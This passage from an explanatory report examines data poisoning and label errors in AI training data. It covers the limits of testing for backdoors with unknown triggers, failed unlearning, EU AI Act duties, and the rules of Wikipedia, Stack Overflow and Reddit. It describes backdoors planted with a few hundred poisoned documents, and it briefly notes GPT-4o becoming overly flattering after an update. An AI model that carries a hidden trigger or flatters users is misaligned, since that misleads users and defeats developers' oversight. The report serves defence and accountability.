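In their audit of ten test sets, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method to choose which labels people should check. On average, the checkers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The method is therefore a good way to direct human effort, but automatically deleting everything it flags would remove about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

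Software that uses a classifier to flag wrong labels can't find errors that the classifier has learned to make. If raters mislabel 60% of sarcastic comments, the classifier will learn to predict the wrong label for sarcasm. The software will then miss those errors and may flag the 40% of labels that are correct.

### Testing, tracing and unlearning

After training, developers can question a model to look for signs of bad data. Ordinary benchmarks miss most planted falsehoods, and even asking directly about a false fact may not reveal how it affects the model's decisions. Developers should therefore test the tasks that users will rely on, especially in subjects such as medicine. NSA recommends testing again whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model, which is sensible because OpenAI's GPT-4o became overly flattering after an update.

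Tests for backdoors have a more basic limit, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A developer could try every single-token trigger in a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, but couldn't try all 8 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. A clean result therefore shows little more than that the tested prompts didn't activate a backdoor.

After finding a false answer, a developer needs to find out which documents caused it. OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 for open Olmo models, searches their training data for word-for-word matches with an answer. It works only if the data are still available, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. A document that doesn't match may still have caused it, because a model can change the wording or the figures, as in the bushfire experiment. Other methods estimate how an answer would change if the model hadn't been trained on a particular document,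 but they require a lot of computation for large models and give only approximate results.

Retraining without the bad documents is the most reliable remedy, provided the developer can identify them all, but the developer must pay for the training again. Unlearning methods aim for the same result by adjusting the finished model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. Further training on correct statements has a similar weakness, as the experiments with false capitals showed.

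Developers can also limit the damage in advance by training several models and comparing their answers, as the NSA suggests. This helps only if the models are trained on different data. If a developer splits a training set at random between five models, 250 poisoned documents become about 50 per model, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. But each model then learns from only a fifth of the data, and answering each question takes five times as much computation, which few developers of large chatbots would accept.

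### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act contains a duty to prevent and detect data poisoning, as the Monash academics say, but the duty covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it was trained on web data, although a recruitment tool built on the same model may be.

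The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to track where their data came from, manage steps such as labelling and cleaning, look for biases and identify gaps. Training data must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the intended purpose. The plain-language summary on the same page leaves out "to the best extent possible" and so requires error-free data, an impossible standard, but only the article itself is binding.

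Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness (coping with errors and faults) and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that adversarial or non-adversarial problems in training data can cause unwanted changes in a model's output. Article 15 covers both kinds of problem.

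The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

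General-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots, fall under other rules, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document how a model was trained and tested, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must cover where the data came from, how it was filtered and any measures to detect unsuitable sources, according to Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of the act's list. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but the public can't. Developers of open-source models don't have to produce the documentation unless their models pose what the act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

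The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the training-data summary must list the top 10% of the web domains the developer scraped, with a shorter list for small companies. It must also disclose whether the developer trained on users' interactions with its products. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary. Since 2 August 2026, regulators have been able to fine companies that don't publish one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

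A forum's members could therefore learn that a developer scraped their site, but not which posts it used or whether it checked them. Attackers could also use the list to choose where to post. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers publishing their training data and filters, though nobody has measured how much this helps attackers.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55, including adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The article doesn't mention poisoned training data. No provision for general-purpose models sets an accuracy standard for training data comparable to the one in Article 10.

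### What official guidance recommends

The US guidance is not legally binding, although a customer could make it part of a contract. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the NSA document, which CISA helped write. NIST's classification of attacks, which also discusses countermeasures, is voluntary too.

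NSA and its partners say that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until there is some way to establish trust in it. Taken literally, this would rule out many university projects. Yet in the same document they concede that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor", and they don't prescribe a method.

The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This can work against a false claim about a subject that the clean data also cover, but it protects poorly against a rare trigger, as the 250-document experiments showed a few months later.

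The document also misreports the 6.5% success rate of well-timed Wikipedia edits as the share of the encyclopedia that attackers could poison. It suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary changes in its input, although a backdoor may cause no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

### Rules on Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit

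English Wikipedia now prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Its volunteers adopted the rule on 20 March 2026 because machine-written text often breaks the site's content policies, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The article also quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed". *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that the previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the result and the model adds no content. They may also still use one for translation, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026).

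The German Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February, with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The same article reports a warning in the English rules that some people naturally write like language models. Editors who judge by style alone will therefore accuse some honest contributors. The rules also cover how an editor produced a text, not whether it is true, so Wikipedia still relies on its sourcing rules and on volunteers who revert bad edits to deal with false statements that people write themselves.

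Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022. Its moderators said the answers were often wrong but looked good and were easy to produce. Many moderators went on strike in 2023 after the company restricted the removal of suspected AI posts, partly because it was concerned that moderators were wrongly suspending people. Stricter enforcement removes more bad answers but also punishes more innocent users, just as a developer's stricter filter removes more bad data but also discards more good data.

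Beyond its site-wide rules against spam and deceptive AI-generated content, Reddit leaves many decisions about machine-written posts to the volunteers who run each forum.

Both companies also license their users' posts to AI developers, including Google and OpenAI. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, Reddit reported data-licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any guarantee of accuracy. Publicly, Reddit has promised its partners structured access to current posts, and Stack Overflow has advertised its content as trusted and accurate. Neither promise guarantees that a particular post is true. Reddit's standard terms for software developers provide the data "as is".

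Reddit also says that its partners must respect users' deletions and Reddit's own removals. This could keep known spam out of the next training set, though it can't remove spam from an existing model. The NSA advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A seller that never looks for poison could honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only data already known to be compromised.

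### Who should be responsible

Developers have the clearest responsibility for what their models do. They choose the data, earn money from the result and are the only ones who can test the model before release. They can also see patterns that nobody else can. If a thousand people sincerely repeat a misconception, none of them has done much wrong, and the forums where they post may not notice, but the developer has all thousand statements and can spot the repetition.

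Developers can't reasonably be expected to remove every error from their training data. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 30,000 years of nonstop reading to get through the roughly 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix. But developers should still record sources, filter known poison and test their models on subjects where a mistake could injure someone. The amount of checking should also depend on how the model will be used. A university group that releases a small research model owes less than a company that sells a medical assistant, even if both used the same web crawl.

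Platforms can see that 50 enthusiastic reviewers registered on the same afternoon or share an internet address, but developers can't, because a crawler saves only the reviews. Platforms can also remove a planted post before several developers copy it, which takes less work than having each developer look for it separately. But a blogger whose site is crawled without payment has made no promise to any AI company, so she owes developers nothing beyond the reasonable moderation she owes her readers.

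A platform that sells its data for training should tell buyers which posts it has removed and which accounts it suspects of manipulation, as far as privacy law allows. It should also spend some of the income on moderation, because otherwise volunteers on sites such as Reddit do unpaid quality control for data that both the platform and the buyer profit from.

Sometimes only the contributor knows that a statement is false. A platform may never find out, for example, that a seller invented a customer's recovery. This is a good reason to hold liars responsible, and some already face legal penalties. But contributors are a poor safeguard, because deceptive ones won't cooperate and sincerely mistaken ones don't know they are wrong.

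Each party is responsible for its own failures, even when others contribute to the same harm. If a company plants a false claim about a supplement, a forum ignores its members' complaints and a developer releases a health chatbot without testing it, each has failed in a separate duty. The company is the most to blame for the lie, but the developer is still answerable to the injured user for not testing the chatbot.

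Developers should also do more to prevent errors that take longer to correct. A company whose tool looks up its answers, as DuckDuckGo's does, should let people report errors and act on the reports quickly. Falsehoods that a model has learned in training are harder to remove, so its developer should do more of the checking before training begins.
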